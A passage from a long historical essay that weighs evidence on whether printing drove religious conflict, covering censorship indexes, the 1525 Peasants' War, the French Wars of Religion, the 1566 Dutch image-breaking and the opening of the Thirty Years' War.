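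After the Paris index, a banned author's chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade fell by 1.5 percentage points. The 2021 version describes this as a fall of about two-thirds from a starting level of 2.3%. In a 2023 draft, Becker and colleagues report the same 1.5-point fall and the same number of observations, but a starting level of 6.6%, which makes the fall only 23%. The table repeats the calculation for four other indexes.

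| Index | Fall in chance of being printed | As a share of the 2021 starting level | As a share of the 2023 starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 1.5 points | 65% | 23% |
| Louvain, 1546 | 1.3 points | 50% | 21% |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.4 points | 74% | 25% |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.5 points (weak evidence) | 100% | 33% |
| Parma, 1580 | 0.6 points | 55% | 23% |

The later figures are more believable, because the earlier ones imply that the Roman Index eliminated its targets completely. A cut of a fifth to a third is substantial, but it left most of the printing in place. The effect was stronger under the government that issued the index. The Paris index had an effect of 2.1 points inside France and 1.3 outside, and the Louvain index had an effect of 2.5 points inside the Low Countries and 1.0 outside.

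The Venetian result is puzzling. Becker and colleagues find an effect even in the first ten years, but Venice never enforced its list of 1549, and Comino and colleagues found no fall in output there until 1559. The reason may be that the 500 km circle used by Becker and colleagues includes Augsburg and Nuremberg, where the emperor's victory of 1547 had just put Protestants on the defensive. If so, part of the list's apparent effect was due to that military victory.

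Censorship could also change what people wrote. For *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023), Blasutto and de la Croix collected data on scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. Counting every edition, the median published scholar in Italy had 93 publications in 1470–1539 but 27 in 1680–1749. Across Europe, the median fell only from 53 to 51.

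They then built a mathematical model in which each generation of authors learns from the books it inherits and produces either "conformist" or "non-conformist" work. The model reproduces the Italian data if the Church censored 18% of non-conformist books. Under that assumption, the share of non-conformist authors fell from 52% to 29%. Without censorship, the average scholar's output would have been 43% higher, on a logarithmic scale that reduces the weight of the most prolific authors. The effect of Italy's economic decline was about a quarter as large.

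These numbers depend heavily on the model, since nobody can observe how many scholars would have chosen forbidden subjects. They also concern scholarship in general, not the spread of Protestantism. Half of the estimated loss came from authors moving to safer work, and the other half from the removal of books. A modest rate of censorship could therefore have a large effect over several generations.

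### Self-censorship

In the University of Chicago interview *Historian Ada Palmer traces censorship of radical ideas across centuries*, Palmer argues more broadly that most censorship is self-censorship, which authorities deliberately encourage. In her view, the Inquisition seldom tried to destroy existing information. It put more effort into controlling who could read what and making people afraid of it.

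Her main example is the condemnation of Galileo in 1633. It failed to suppress his ideas, but it frightened René Descartes into withholding a treatise he had just finished. He later published a more orthodox version. Descartes was living in the Dutch Republic at the time, where the Inquisition had no power over him.

Nobody can count the books that people decided not to write, so Palmer's claim about "most" censorship is a judgement. Some evidence from Venice supports it. The firms most exposed to the indexes became less willing to publish living literary authors, even ones no index had named. The vague rules of 1564 probably added to this caution. The Italian model is weaker support than it first appears, because in its main version authors turn to safe subjects when fewer good forbidden books are left to learn from, not because they are afraid.

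If Palmer is right, studies of banned authors underestimate what censorship achieved. Such studies also cannot show whether a printer complied because he feared the Inquisition or because he agreed with it. Becker and colleagues found that several indexes worked better in areas where more places were named after saints, which they take as a sign that some printers complied out of piety.

### What is left of "without printing, no Reformation"

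Moeller's slogan is too strong if taken literally. The Hussites began without printing presses, yet they defied the pope, won over most of a kingdom and kept their church for two centuries. They also moved quickly, taking control of Prague within about five years of Hus's death, while Zürich took six years from Zwingli's arrival to abolish the Mass.

The evidence better supports a narrower version of the slogan, that without printing the Reformation would not have happened in so many places at once. Hus's movement took over one kingdom and its neighbour Moravia, whereas Luther's gained supporters within a few years in cities hundreds of miles apart, under dozens of rulers. Printing is a good explanation for this difference, though not the only one, since Luther wrote in the main language of the Empire and Hus's followers mostly used Czech. But print spread Luther's movement widely only where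 rulers could not or would not stop it.

The Hussite wars are also relevant to the last step of the popular claim, from religious division to war. The Hussites fought crusading armies from much of Europe for more than a decade, and neither side had printed propaganda. Religious war did not require the press, so any claim that printing caused the later wars needs evidence from those wars.

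## The Peasants' War of 1525

The Peasants' War was the first mass violence after the Reformation began, and it is the best case for a direct link between printing and armed conflict. In the spring of 1525, bands of peasants and townspeople took over large parts of southern and central Germany. Most of them appealed to the same printed programme, the Twelve Articles. But Catholic and evangelical princes fought together against the rebels, so the war is better evidence about print and revolt than about print and religious war.

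### From local complaints to a common programme

The trouble began in June 1524 at Stühlingen, on the southern edge of the Black Forest. In the middle of the harvest, the countess of Lupfen ordered her peasants to collect snail shells, which her household used as thread bobbins. In *Emotions and the German Peasants' War of 1524–6*, the Oxford historian Lyndal Roper describes the sixty-two complaints they sent to the imperial court, which included having to pick juniper berries for their lord. Peasants elsewhere drew up their own lists that autumn. Around Nuremberg they complained of having to sit up all night to keep wild boars off their crops, and in the south many objected that free women became serfs when they married into a lordship.

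Little evidence survives from the following winter, but peasants visited one another, often at night, and compared grievances. At New Year the subjects of the abbot of Kempten revolted, and contemporaries dated the start of the war to this revolt. In mid-February a crowd at Werdenstein told their lord that they wanted a different preacher and "to have a lord no more".

Between 27 February and 1 March, a furrier and a pastor in the imperial city of Memmingen condensed the complaints of the Upper Swabian peasants into the Twelve Articles, a short text with biblical references for every demand. The first article claimed the right of each congregation to choose its pastor. Others dealt with tithes, rents, labour services, hunting, fishing and common land. The article on serfdom argued that nobody could be a serf because Christ had redeemed everyone with his blood, the shepherd as well as the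 highest lord. Unlike a local complaint about snail shells, this argument applied to any lordship in the Empire.

A printer in Augsburg published the Articles in March, and others soon reprinted them. A review of Roper's book *Summer of Fire and Blood* in the London Review of Books (2025) puts the total at 25,000 copies, presumably based on about twenty-five editions and the usual assumption of a thousand copies each. Peter Rückert writes in *Archivnachrichten* (2023), the magazine of the Baden-Württemberg state archives, that almost all the rebel groups soon invoked the Articles. Rebel bands on the march sometimes had a scribe write to the next town in the language of the Articles, asking whether its citizens were with them or against them.

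### Defeat

At first the rebels met little resistance. Castles surrendered without a shot, and the rebels attacked about a third of all monasteries and convents. The Swabian League, an alliance of southern princes, nobles and cities, won its first victories in April. On 16 April rebels at Weinsberg killed some two dozen captured nobles and their attendants by making them run between rows of lances. After that the lords largely stopped negotiating.

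| Date | Revolt | Print |
|---|---|---|
| June 1524 | Stühlingen peasants rebel | |
| January–February 1525 | Kempten revolt; gatherings across Upper Swabia | |
| March 1525 | Bands grow into armies | Twelve Articles |
| April 1525 | Defeats at Leipheim and Wurzach; Weinsberg killings | Luther's *Admonition to Peace* (last week of the month) |
| May 1525 | Defeats at Böblingen (12 May) and Frankenhausen (15 May), and in Alsace | Luther's tract against the peasants (after 6 May) |
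| June 1525 | Defeats at Königshofen and Ingolstadt in Franconia | Reprints and replies |

In a 2025 post for the London Review of Books, Roper put the number of peasants killed at between 70,000 and 100,000. Politi (2026), reviewing Gerd Schwerhoff's *Der Bauernkrieg*, considers figures from the time completely unreliable, because the writers had reasons to exaggerate and people are bad at estimating crowds. His best example is the bishopric of Trent, where unusually full records show that the authorities convicted 188 rebels but sentenced only five to death. This shows that official punishment could be lenient in one territory, but it doesn't indicate how many people died in battle, which is how most of the deaths occurred. Still, Roper quotes a chronicler who thought that the League's troops alone had killed 100,000, and the modern estimates may be partly based on guesses like his.

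### Kaufmann's case for print

In *Der Bauernkrieg* (2024), Thomas Kaufmann, a church historian at Göttingen, argues that the war existed because the media initiated and staged it. He is writing about the war as an event that crossed regional boundaries, rather than as a series of local risings, and he doesn't claim that printers invented the peasants' grievances. He thinks there would have been no Peasants' War without the rapid printing of the Twelve Articles and a companion text, the Memmingen Federal Ordinance, and the reactions to them. This is a claim about a necessary cause, like Moeller's slogan about the Reformation.

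Part of Kaufmann's evidence is a body of about 250 printed works on the war, including lists of demands, treaties, sermons, dialogues and songs. They came mainly from the south-west and central Germany, where the fighting took place, while the north produced almost none. This overlap suggests that printing may have helped spread the war, but printers also wrote about what was happening around them. Kaufmann notes that the north played little part in Reformation publishing generally, so the pattern is not unique to the war.

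Kaufmann's argument about the Twelve Articles is more original. Their title presented them as the articles of all peasants, although peasants had no single organisation. In a 2023 lecture summarised on the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's page *Thomas Kaufmann*, he said that the text "created, in a sense, what it claimed to represent". A villager in Franconia who read or heard the Articles could see his quarrel with an abbot as part of a cause shared by people in Swabia. Kaufmann doubts that the text came directly from peasants. According to the University of Siegen's *The Peasants' War. A media event*, which reports a talk he gave in late 2025, he attributes it to evangelical citizens of Memmingen.

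Print had also changed the image of peasants before 1525. Astrologers had predicted peasant revolts for 1524, and for several years evangelical pamphlets had shown the peasant as a sturdy defender of the gospel. Roper makes a similar point about the pamphlets. One popular author, Diepold Peringer, was a priest who posed as an illiterate peasant and fooled even Luther's friend Georg Spalatin. Such works may have made townspeople more sympathetic to the rebels, though nobody can show how many rebels had seen them.

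The English edition, *The German Peasants' War of 1525* (2026), has a milder subtitle, *A Conflict Powered by Print*. Fuchs (2026), reviewing the German edition, accepts that the war was probably the first major European event that the media accompanied and exploited in this way, but she does not fully accept that the media caused it. In her view, printed works certainly helped to spread the revolt, but so did personal contacts among those involved.

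### Did the Articles come too late to cause it?

The dates support Fuchs's caution. By the time the Twelve Articles went on sale, Stühlingen had been in revolt for nine months and Kempten for two. Hyperallergic's headline, *How the First "Viral" Media Spawned a Peasant Uprising in Germany*, therefore goes too far, at least for the Articles, which drew on a revolt already under way.

Earlier pamphlets may have contributed to the revolt. Luther had at first said that congregations should have the right to call their own preachers, and this demand became the first of the Twelve Articles. In October 1524 the villagers of Wendelstein, near Nuremberg, told a new pastor in his contract that he was their servant, not their lord. A Nuremberg printer published the contract, so other villages could copy its terms. Kaufmann thinks Luther's publications influenced the rebels much more than later Lutherans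 wanted to admit. This is plausible for the religious demands, but peasants had resented labour services and their lords' hunting rights long before Luther.

Historians have several other explanations for the unrest. Peer Frieß, in an interview in *Einsichten + Perspektiven* (2025), points to a growing population, a worsening climate, early capitalism and lords who tried to turn their rights into money. The *London Review of Books* attributes the peasants' assertiveness more to confidence than to desperation, because their position had improved since the Black Death. Both may be right, since conditions varied widely. The rebels who broke into Neustift, a monastery in the Tyrol, in May 1525 focused particularly on the account books. Politi cites research showing that about three-quarters of these rebels were deep in debt for unpaid rents and dues.

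Peasants had grievances in both Upper Swabia and neighbouring eastern Switzerland, but only those in Upper Swabia went to war. Stefan Sonderegger compares the two regions in *Akteure des Bauernkriegs im deutschen Südwesten* (2025), a collection edited by Hirbodian, Holtz and Weber. Lords in both were tightening their control while harvests failed and debts rose. Pamphlets could easily have crossed Lake Constance, so print is unlikely to explain the difference. In the same volume, David von Mayenburg examines attempts to settle the first disputes at Stühlingen and nearby by negotiation or in court. All these attempts failed, and the greatest drawback of going to court was the delay.

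### Earlier risings without a printed programme

Kaufmann mainly compares the revolt of 1525 with the risings of the previous generation. Between 1493 and 1517, conspirators along the upper Rhine repeatedly planned revolts under the sign of the *Bundschuh*, a peasant's laced shoe. In 1514 the "Poor Conrad" movement rebelled against taxes in Württemberg. Printing was already well established, and these rebels had oaths, emblems and religious arguments, but they had no printed programme. None of their risings mobilised as many people or spread as far as the revolt of 1525.

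The comparison is fair but cannot isolate the effect of print, because the earlier risings also came before the Reformation. By 1525 many villages had heard evangelical preachers, and rulers were already quarrelling over Luther. In *Auf dem Weg zum Bauernkrieg*, his 2024 study of the earlier risings, Schwerhoff argues that the Reformation gave previously fragmented movements a common direction. Since the Reformation itself spread partly through pamphlets, he and Kaufmann hold similar views on this point. But a revolt could cross regional boundaries without the press. The English rebels of 1381 rose in several counties within weeks and entered London, a century before England had a printer. Unlike the Germans, they had the advantage of a single king and government to appeal to.

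### Brotherhood on the march

Roper starts from what the rebels did, because they left few writings of their own. The main evidence for their sense of unity is the oath of brotherhood. Villages and bands swore to protect one another, and the bands pressed towns and even nobles to join. At the castle of Lauda, rebels voted, by raising their fingers, to spare their captives and accept them as brothers. Invitations to join often came with a threat. One commander warned the community of Bietigheim that if it refused, "we will come to you, and you won't be laughing".

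In Roper's account, marching turned these oaths into a shared way of life. Thousands of people left their fields at the busiest time of year, slept and ate together, and emptied the cellars of monasteries that had dominated the land around them. Religion gave this experience meaning. Evangelical preachers were now giving everyone the communion wine, as the Hussites had done, so peasants could believe that the clergy had long kept from them the blood with which Christ had bought their freedom.

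This explains better than any pamphlet how a few hundred people became an army and why they took such risks. But much of the evidence comes from hostile chroniclers, and Roper has to infer the peasants' feelings from their actions. Like Kaufmann's, her account also has difficulty with the earlier risings. The Bundschuh rebels had sworn oaths too, and previous revolts had already argued that Christ's sacrifice made people free, so brotherhood alone cannot explain why the revolt of 1525 was so much larger.

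Roper also discusses print. The *London Review of Books* review quotes her remark on the Articles that "you could pick them up and hold them in your hand" and point to the biblical passages.

### How united were the rebels?

The historian Peter Blickle gave the war its most influential modern interpretation in *Die Revolution von 1525* (1975). He called it a revolution of the "common man", meaning peasants, townspeople and miners who had no share in government. He argued that they wanted to replace feudal lordship with a society based on self-governing communities and the gospel. If he is right, the Twelve Articles expressed an aim that many people already shared, and print helped them act on it together.

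Schwerhoff doubts that this group existed as a lasting alliance. According to a review in *Schwäbische Heimat* (2025), his *Der Bauernkrieg* (2024) follows events region by region and shows how news of one rising, spread by word of mouth as well as in print, affected others. He objects that peasants, townspeople and miners did not fight together for long, and that "common man" is a vague term. He also questions the word "revolution", partly because rulers could reform the Church from above without disrupting the rest of society. Politi replies that turning the whole clergy into laymen would have caused an upheaval in Europe's economy and society. Politi has a point about the rebels' aims, but Schwerhoff's doubts about their unity are harder to answer.

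Roper's examples support those doubts. Bands often refused to help one another, and some called peasants from other regions foreigners. The Upper Swabians made peace with the League in the Treaty of Weingarten in April, while others fought on. Casimir Bumiller, in Hirbodian and colleagues' collection, finds that a "Christian Brotherhood" in the Hegau, the Black Forest and the Breisgau then took over the Upper Swabians' role. The Brotherhood relied mainly on the Memmingen Federal Ordinance, which the bands' writing offices sent one another in a long and a short version. Under the ordinance, anyone who refused to join faced the "worldly ban", a form of boycott. Letters and messengers connected neighbouring bands, and the printed Articles reached people much further away.

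The evidence therefore supports a limited version of Kaufmann's thesis. Print is the best explanation for how rebels in distant regions came to make the same demands within weeks, but it did not start the revolt or give it a common command. Serious risings would probably have happened in 1525 without the press, but they would have been fewer or less alike.

### Print against the peasants

The rebels' opponents used the press more than the rebels did. Luther was the most printed author on the war. Fuchs reports from Kaufmann's book that most of the 250 or so works on the war came from supporters of the Reformation or criticised the peasants. Songs about the war circulated mainly after the fighting and warned people never to rebel again.

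Luther first answered the Twelve Articles in his *Admonition to Peace*, which criticised both sides and urged them to negotiate. Historians have usually thought he wrote it during a journey through Thuringia between 16 April and 6 May. Kaufmann argues from the early printings that Luther finished it before he left Wittenberg, and that it came out in the last week of April. Soon after his return, Luther reissued it with a new text against the rebels, known in English as *Against the Robbing and Murdering Hordes of Peasants*. In the new text he called on the lords to kill rebels like mad dogs and promised a blessed death to anyone who fell fighting them.

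This tract appeared too late to have started the slaughter, since the Swabian League had already been killing peasants for a month. At most a few copies could have reached Frankenhausen, some 75 miles from Wittenberg, before the princes destroyed the Thuringian army there on 15 May, and the princes had already gathered their troops. The tract may have hardened attitudes before the June battles in Franconia and the executions that followed, but after Weinsberg the lords had little need of Luther's encouragement.

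The attack did far more damage to Luther's reputation. In the Wittenberg edition, it followed the appeal for peace. The Dresden press of his opponent Hieronymus Emser then published the attack by itself. Kaufmann regards this as a hostile act that made it look as if Luther had abruptly changed sides and was to blame for thousands of deaths. Even some of Luther's supporters were appalled by the killing and by his failure to condemn it.

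Luther and his followers answered the Catholic accusations against him by blaming Thomas Müntzer, a radical preacher who had joined the Thuringian rebels and whom the princes executed in May. Kaufmann attributes Müntzer's fame largely to these Lutheran attacks. Müntzer's own ambitions were more local, and under questioning he said he had hoped to win Hesse and the land within ten miles of Mühlhausen (about seventy kilometres in modern terms).

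The name "Peasants' War" first appears in a song printed in 1525. The name was probably meant as mockery, since waging war was the business of lords. Print's effect on how the war was remembered is thus easier to demonstrate than its effect on the fighting. The peasants' defeat strengthened the princes, and Fuchs notes that in many territories this also helped to establish the Reformation, now under the ruler's control.

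## The French Wars of Religion and the Dutch Revolt

Unlike the Peasants' War, the French wars that began in 1562 set Catholics against Protestants, so they are a better test of whether print led to religious war.

King Henry II died after a jousting accident in 1559. His son Francis II succeeded him at fifteen, and another son, Charles IX, took the throne the next year at ten, while noble families competed to control them. The Guises led the strict Catholics. The Prince of Condé, and later Admiral Coligny, led the Huguenots, as French Protestants came to be known. In January 1562 the government of the boys' mother, Catherine de Medici, granted the Huguenots freedom of worship. In March the Duke of Guise's men killed Protestants at a service in Vassy, and the Huguenots took up arms. Benedict (2016), in *Were the French Wars of Religion Really Wars of Religion?*, counts eight civil wars between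 then and 1598. The main issues until 1584 were how freely the Huguenots could worship and whose advice the king would follow. Then the Protestant Henry of Navarre became heir to the throne, and the Catholic League fought to keep him from it. Henry converted to Catholicism in 1593, and in 1598 he gave the Huguenots limited rights in the Edict of Nantes.

The most notorious massacre began in Paris on 24 August 1572, St Bartholomew's Day. Protestant nobles had come to the city for Navarre's wedding to the king's sister, and two days earlier a gunman had wounded Coligny. Guise and the king's guards killed Coligny and other Protestant leaders. Parisians then killed thousands more people, and the killing spread to other cities over the following weeks.

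### Crowds as priests and judges

Crowds did much of the killing in these years. In *The Rites of Violence* (1973), Natalie Zemon Davis argued that they acted with purpose. Rioters wanted to prove the other side's beliefs false and to rid their town of a pollution that would anger God. They also thought they were doing the work of magistrates who had failed to punish heresy or idolatry.

In Angers, for example, Catholics paraded a gilded French Bible through the streets on the end of a halberd, declared that the Huguenots' truth had been hanged, and threw the book into the river. In Provins in October 1572, a group of boys retried a Huguenot whom the authorities had already hanged. They chose lawyers and judges from among themselves, argued the case before a hundred spectators, and then dragged the body away and burned it. Protestant crowds could be just as sure of their authority. In Agen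 in 1561, artisans decided that if they waited for their church's governing council to remove the images, "it would never be done", so they smashed the images overnight.

Hunger does not explain these riots. Grain was cheap and plentiful in Paris in September 1557, when a crowd attacked a secret Protestant meeting on the rue Saint-Jacques.

Print has a small role in Davis's account. Books and the people who made them appear mostly as targets. In 1562 a Paris crowd dragged the Protestant printer Roc Le Frère to a place where the city executed heretics, and burned him. Sermons, religious processions and membership in militias and other local groups gave rioters their sense of permission. On 3 May 1562 Protestants broke images in both Gien and Rouen after sermons on the same chapter of Deuteronomy, which commands the Israelites to overthrow the altars of other gods. One Paris friar, Jean de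 Han, told Catholics that they could not rely on royal judges to punish heretics and would have to act themselves, and a riot followed.

Authors could be more careful in print than in the pulpit. In 1568 the Jesuit Emond Auger published a book calling for a holy war to exterminate the heretics, but he addressed his instructions only to the king. In 1572 he reportedly preached to listeners in Bordeaux that the angel of the Lord had carried out God's judgement in Paris and would soon do the same in their city. The massacre there began a few days later. Part of the evidence for this sermon comes from Jean Crespin, a Protestant who had reason to blame a Jesuit, so Auger's exact words are uncertain.

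A Protestant tract published in Lyon in 1563 defended private people who fought for their religion without waiting for a magistrate. But Protestant crowds had been breaking religious images for at least two years by then, and Lyon's pastors condemned the tract.

### Preachers and militiamen

Denis Crouzet, a historian at the Sorbonne, puts fear of the end of the world at the centre of his explanation of the violence. Goderniaux (2025) reviews his latest book, *Paris criminel* (2024), in *A total history of the Saint-Bartholomew's Day Massacre*. Crouzet argues that preachers in the 1550s warned Catholics that they had to act to avoid God's anger. When the king ordered the killing of the Protestant leaders in 1572, Parisians took it as the signal to purge the city. Crouzet estimates that four to seven thousand people died. He holds the whole city responsible, including those who watched or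 kept quiet.

Crouzet's evidence is mainly printed works, but he attributes the massacre mostly to the preachers and the king. Preaching and print are hard to separate in the case of François Le Picart, a Paris preacher whom Crouzet regards as a forerunner of the violence. *Eschatology in Preaching on the Eve of the French Wars of Religion* (2025) describes how his sermons survived. Le Picart died in 1556, and printers published most of the collections in the 1560s from notes that listeners had taken. The theologian René Benoist doubted the texts until he saw some of these notes, then vouched for the texts in a preface. He may well have been right, but historians are reading sermons from the 1550s in books that a publisher produced as polemics for the 1560s, so some of the militancy could come from the later decade.

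Barbara Diefendorf gives more weight to local circumstances in *Beneath the Cross* (1991), her study of Paris in the fifteen years before the massacre. Parisian Catholics thought of their society as one body, an idea they expressed by sharing blessed bread at Mass. Their religion was also closely tied to loyalty to the king and the city, so they saw a Huguenot as a rebel as well as a heretic. Radical preachers increased the tension, as did royal edicts of toleration, which brought Protestants back to their homes and offices. But Diefendorf finds that the preachers were mostly reluctant to tell people to take the law into their own hands. Print mattered more for the survival of the Protestant minority, which bought psalms and other books from secret pedlars.

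Diefendorf also drew attention to the role of the city militia, whose members guarded the gates and patrolled their own districts. Jérémie Foa developed this point in *Tous ceux qui tombent* (2021), using prison registers and notaries' records. In *The Saint Bartholomew's Day massacre up close*, Hamilton (2022) summarises Foa's thesis that the massacre was "prepared but not premeditated". Three militiamen, Thomas Croizier, Nicolas Pezou and Claude Chenet, made about half of the 504 arrests of Protestants that Foa found in one prison's registers for the years before 1572. All three were among the leading killers in August 1572. They already knew where their victims lived, and some profited from the killings, including Croizier, who moved into the house of a murdered Protestant goldsmith.

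Foa and Crouzet disagree about how many people took part in the massacre. Foa blames a small group, and his notarial records show other Parisians signing leases and marriage contracts that week. Crouzet replies that an anonymous crowd leaves few names, so any list of killers will be too short. Foa's registers are good evidence of how the killers found their victims but weaker evidence of why they wanted them dead. In *A micro-history of the Saint Bartholomew's Day Massacre*, Amalou (2024) thinks Foa should have said more about fear. Many Catholics remembered 1562, when Protestant forces had occupied cities and wrecked churches. In 1567 Condé's army occupied Saint-Denis, just outside Paris, and the militia searched Protestant homes for signs of a plot.

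None of these historians treats pamphlets as a main cause. Pamphlets may have helped persuade a militiaman that Huguenots were dangerous, but so did sermons and the army outside the walls.

### How Catholics used the press

Luc Racaut gives print a larger role. His thesis *Hatred in Print* (1999) argues that historians wrongly assumed that French Catholics, like German ones, responded slowly and badly to Protestant pamphlets. Paris was the kingdom's largest printing centre. Its printers worked close to the university and the Parlement, the highest court, and theologians and judges were probably their main customers. From 1551 printers needed the approval of both institutions for any religious work. Catholics therefore had an early advantage in using the French press.

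Catholic writers put more effort into discrediting Protestants than into answering their theology. Racaut's book of the same title (2002) has chapters on the main accusations. One was the "blood libel", a charge of ritual murder that Christians had long made against Jews. Others were that Protestants were plotting insurrection, and that their religion overturned the social order and let women rule men. Catholic writers also often compared Protestants to the Albigensians, heretics in southern France against whom the pope had launched a crusade in 1209. The comparison implied that war was the right way to deal with Protestants too. Protestants eventually responded by claiming the Albigensians as their own martyrs.

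Racaut believes that these works had a considerable effect on readers and, through speech, on people who could not read. He thinks they also help to explain why France stayed Catholic. The accusations certainly circulated. Catholics said that Protestants put out the candles at their night meetings and had sex in the dark, and in 1573 a writer in Lyon cited a tract printed in Paris in 1558 in his account of such behaviour. But the story was not new, because Catholics had told it about earlier heretics. Racaut also accepts that sermons were the main way to influence the masses. His explanation for the survival of Catholicism is harder to test, because the crown, the courts and most of the population were Catholic before any of these works appeared.

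Preaching and print worked together in the business of the Paris publisher Nicolas Chesneau, who issued four collections of Le Picart's sermons, each about 700 pages long. In one dedication he said that he wanted to counter the "false books" of the "new Evangelicals". Almost all the volumes went through at least four reprints between 1562 and 1568, so they were probably profitable too. They were much longer and more expensive than pamphlets, and the buyers presumably included priests who needed material for their own sermons. If so, priests were still preaching Le Picart's words years after his death.

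Chesneau was selling these books while the government was trying to make peace between the confessions. Catherine's chancellor, Michel de l'Hospital, favoured conciliation, but most members of the Parlement opposed him. The crown and the censors did not cooperate, so censorship was largely ineffective and printers could publish works that undermined royal policy. Printers did not always act along religious lines. Some Catholic printers kept doing business with Protestant printing towns after the wars began, and from 1573 Geneva's council allowed its printers to produce Catholic works.

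### Which came first, the polemic or the fighting?

Walsby (2023), in *The French book world at the beginning of the Wars of Religion*, describes an "unprecedented outpouring" of polemic during the wars. He finds that the events and controversies of the early 1560s allowed new printing centres to grow at the expense of the old ones. As in Germany forty years earlier, the conflict changed the book trade and was also affected by it.

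The table sets some of the main events beside the preaching and printing of the same years.

| Years | Preaching and print | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| 1557–1558 | Preachers blame heretics for France's defeat at Saint-Quentin; tract against the Calvinist communion | Attack on the rue Saint-Jacques meeting |
| 1559–1560 | First volumes of Le Picart's sermons; manifesto against the Guises | Failed plot at Amboise to separate the king from the Guises; armed bands clash in the south-east |
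| 1561 | Chesneau's first Le Picart collection | Image-breaking at Agen; riot at the church of Saint-Médard in Paris |
| 1562 | Condé's declarations | Vassy; Huguenots seize cities; first civil war |
| 1562–1568 | Repeated reprints of Le Picart | First and second civil wars; third begins |
| 1572 | Auger's sermon in Bordeaux | St Bartholomew's Day massacre |

Religious violence began before the surge in polemic. Catholics in Paris had held processions since 1528 to atone for attacks on statues, hundreds of armed Protestant artisans had marched through Lyon singing psalms in 1551, and armed bands were fighting by 1560. The surge could still have made the violence worse. Some of the new polemic appeared before the first war and may have contributed to the tension of 1561 and early 1562. To measure this, historians would need to know how many editions appeared before Vassy and how many afterwards.

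The case that print contributed to the massacre of 1572 is stronger, because the massacre followed a decade of printed attacks. But that decade also included three civil wars, in which people on both sides lost relatives and property. These losses would have increased hatred even without pamphlets, and the available evidence cannot separate the two influences. The massacre's effect on printing is clearer. Protestants had remained in the Paris book trade through years of persecution, but according to Racaut the massacre finally eliminated them from it.

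### Making the case for war

Pamphlets had a more definite purpose once leaders had decided to fight. The Amboise conspirators of 1560 put up a manifesto on walls in Paris. In it they admitted that some of them wanted religious reform, but insisted that this alone would never have made them take up arms. They said their enemies were the Guises, who had usurped power. In 1562 Condé's followers swore to free the king from the Guises, uphold his edicts and defend the honour of God.

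Benedict sees two reasons for this argument: it answered the charge that heretics were natural rebels, and it appealed to Catholics who disliked the Guises. It left out the role of the churches, through which the Huguenots raised men and money in both 1560 and 1562, often with pastors' encouragement. Much Protestant recruitment therefore depended on personal ties, while the printed declarations addressed a wider public.

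The appeal to Catholics eventually had some success. In the fifth war (1574–1576), the Huguenots fought alongside discontented Catholic nobles. In joint pamphlets, the allies complained about royal misgovernment and said so little about religion that the Venetian ambassador remarked on it. Print may have helped to hold this alliance together, but the nobles already had their own quarrels with the crown. The Catholic League combined causes in a similar way in 1585, when it protested against taxes and royal favourites as well as a Protestant heir. After reading an early League manifesto, the lawyer Étienne Pasquier wrote that even careful men could not tell whether the movement was aimed at the state or the new religion.

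These arguments influenced historians long after the wars. Protestant histories were better documented than Catholic ones, so Jacques-Auguste de Thou, a moderate Catholic, relied on them in his history of the period, published from 1604. Later historians followed him in blaming court factions, and above all the Guises, more than religion. But Sebastian Castellio, an advocate of toleration who watched the first war from Basel, had disputed the Huguenots' political explanation, pointing out that the edict they claimed to defend and the killings at Vassy were both about religion. Recent historians have mostly moved back towards his view.

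### The image-breaking of 1566

A wave of image-breaking came before the war in the Low Countries. Philip II of Spain ruled the provinces through a governor, Margaret of Parma, and punished heresy severely. In April 1566 several hundred nobles petitioned her to relax the laws, and she partly gave way. Calvinist preachers then began drawing thousands of people to sermons in the fields outside towns. On 10 August, after one of these sermons, a crowd attacked a chapel at Steenvoorde in Flanders. Within weeks, image-breakers had damaged hundreds of churches. Philip sent an army under the Duke of Alba the following year, and William of Orange led the first campaign against it in 1568.

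Some economic historians have linked the image-breaking to rising grain prices. Davis thinks the sudden increase in public preaching is a likelier trigger, as Crespin believed at the time. Preaching also seems a likelier trigger than pamphlets, because Protestant books had circulated illegally in the Low Countries for more than forty years without causing destruction on this scale, whereas open-air preaching to such large crowds was new in the summer of 1566. Preachers could address these crowds openly because the government had temporarily lost control. Books may still have contributed by teaching the preachers and providing the psalms that their congregations sang.

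Print became more important once the revolt had leaders who needed money and foreign help. William published a *Justification* of his resistance in 1568 and an *Apology* in 1581, which he sent to the courts of Europe. Like Condé's declarations, these works are good evidence that leaders used print to justify war and seek allies. The evidence that print hardened hostility is weaker but still reasonable, especially for France, where Catholic publishers spread frightening accounts of Protestants and supplied preachers with material. There is little evidence that pamphlets started the violence in either country. The killings of 1572 began after the king had ordered the deaths of the Protestant leaders, and the image-breaking of 1566 followed sermons that the government had failed to prevent.

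## The Thirty Years' War and the British civil wars

The Thirty Years' War killed at least five million people in the Holy Roman Empire, about a fifth of the population, and accounts for most of the deaths that popular histories attribute to the printing press. Those histories depend on the war having been about religion, which many historians doubt. The civil wars in Britain and Ireland are a better test of print's role, because printing surged just before the fighting began in England.

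The war began with a revolt in Bohemia. On 23 May 1618 Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Habsburg officials and their secretary out of a castle window, though all three survived. The nobles feared Archduke Ferdinand, heir to the Austrian Habsburg lands, who was reserving new posts at court and in the army for Catholics. They offered the Bohemian crown to Frederick V, the Calvinist ruler of the Palatinate. Ferdinand, by then emperor, defeated them at White Mountain, near Prague, in November 1620.

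He then gave Frederick's lands and titles to Duke Maximilian of Bavaria and took the estates of many rebel nobles. This left a large group of exiles with little to lose by fighting on. Denmark intervened in 1625 and Sweden in 1630, and France openly entered the war in 1635.

### Was it a religious war?

The Oxford historian Peter Wilson is the best-known critic of the religious interpretation. In *The causes of the Thirty Years War 1618-48* (2008), he described the war as a struggle over the Empire's political and religious order that was "neither inevitable, nor the result of irreconcilable religious antagonism". Tension within the Empire happened to coincide with a crisis in the Habsburg dynasty, and people lost confidence that the emperor could settle old constitutional disputes.

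Wilson (2018), in *The 30 Years' War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague*, wrote that some leading princes, including Frederick and Maximilian, thought their families deserved more influence, while many minor princes and counts wanted more equal rights. The sharpest quarrel was over the territories ruled by bishops and abbots, about a seventh of the Empire. The Peace of Augsburg had reserved them for Catholics, but in deliberately ambiguous terms. Protestant princes wanted these lands for their younger sons, as their Catholic ancestors had, and feared that Catholics would otherwise always outvote them in the Empire's institutions.

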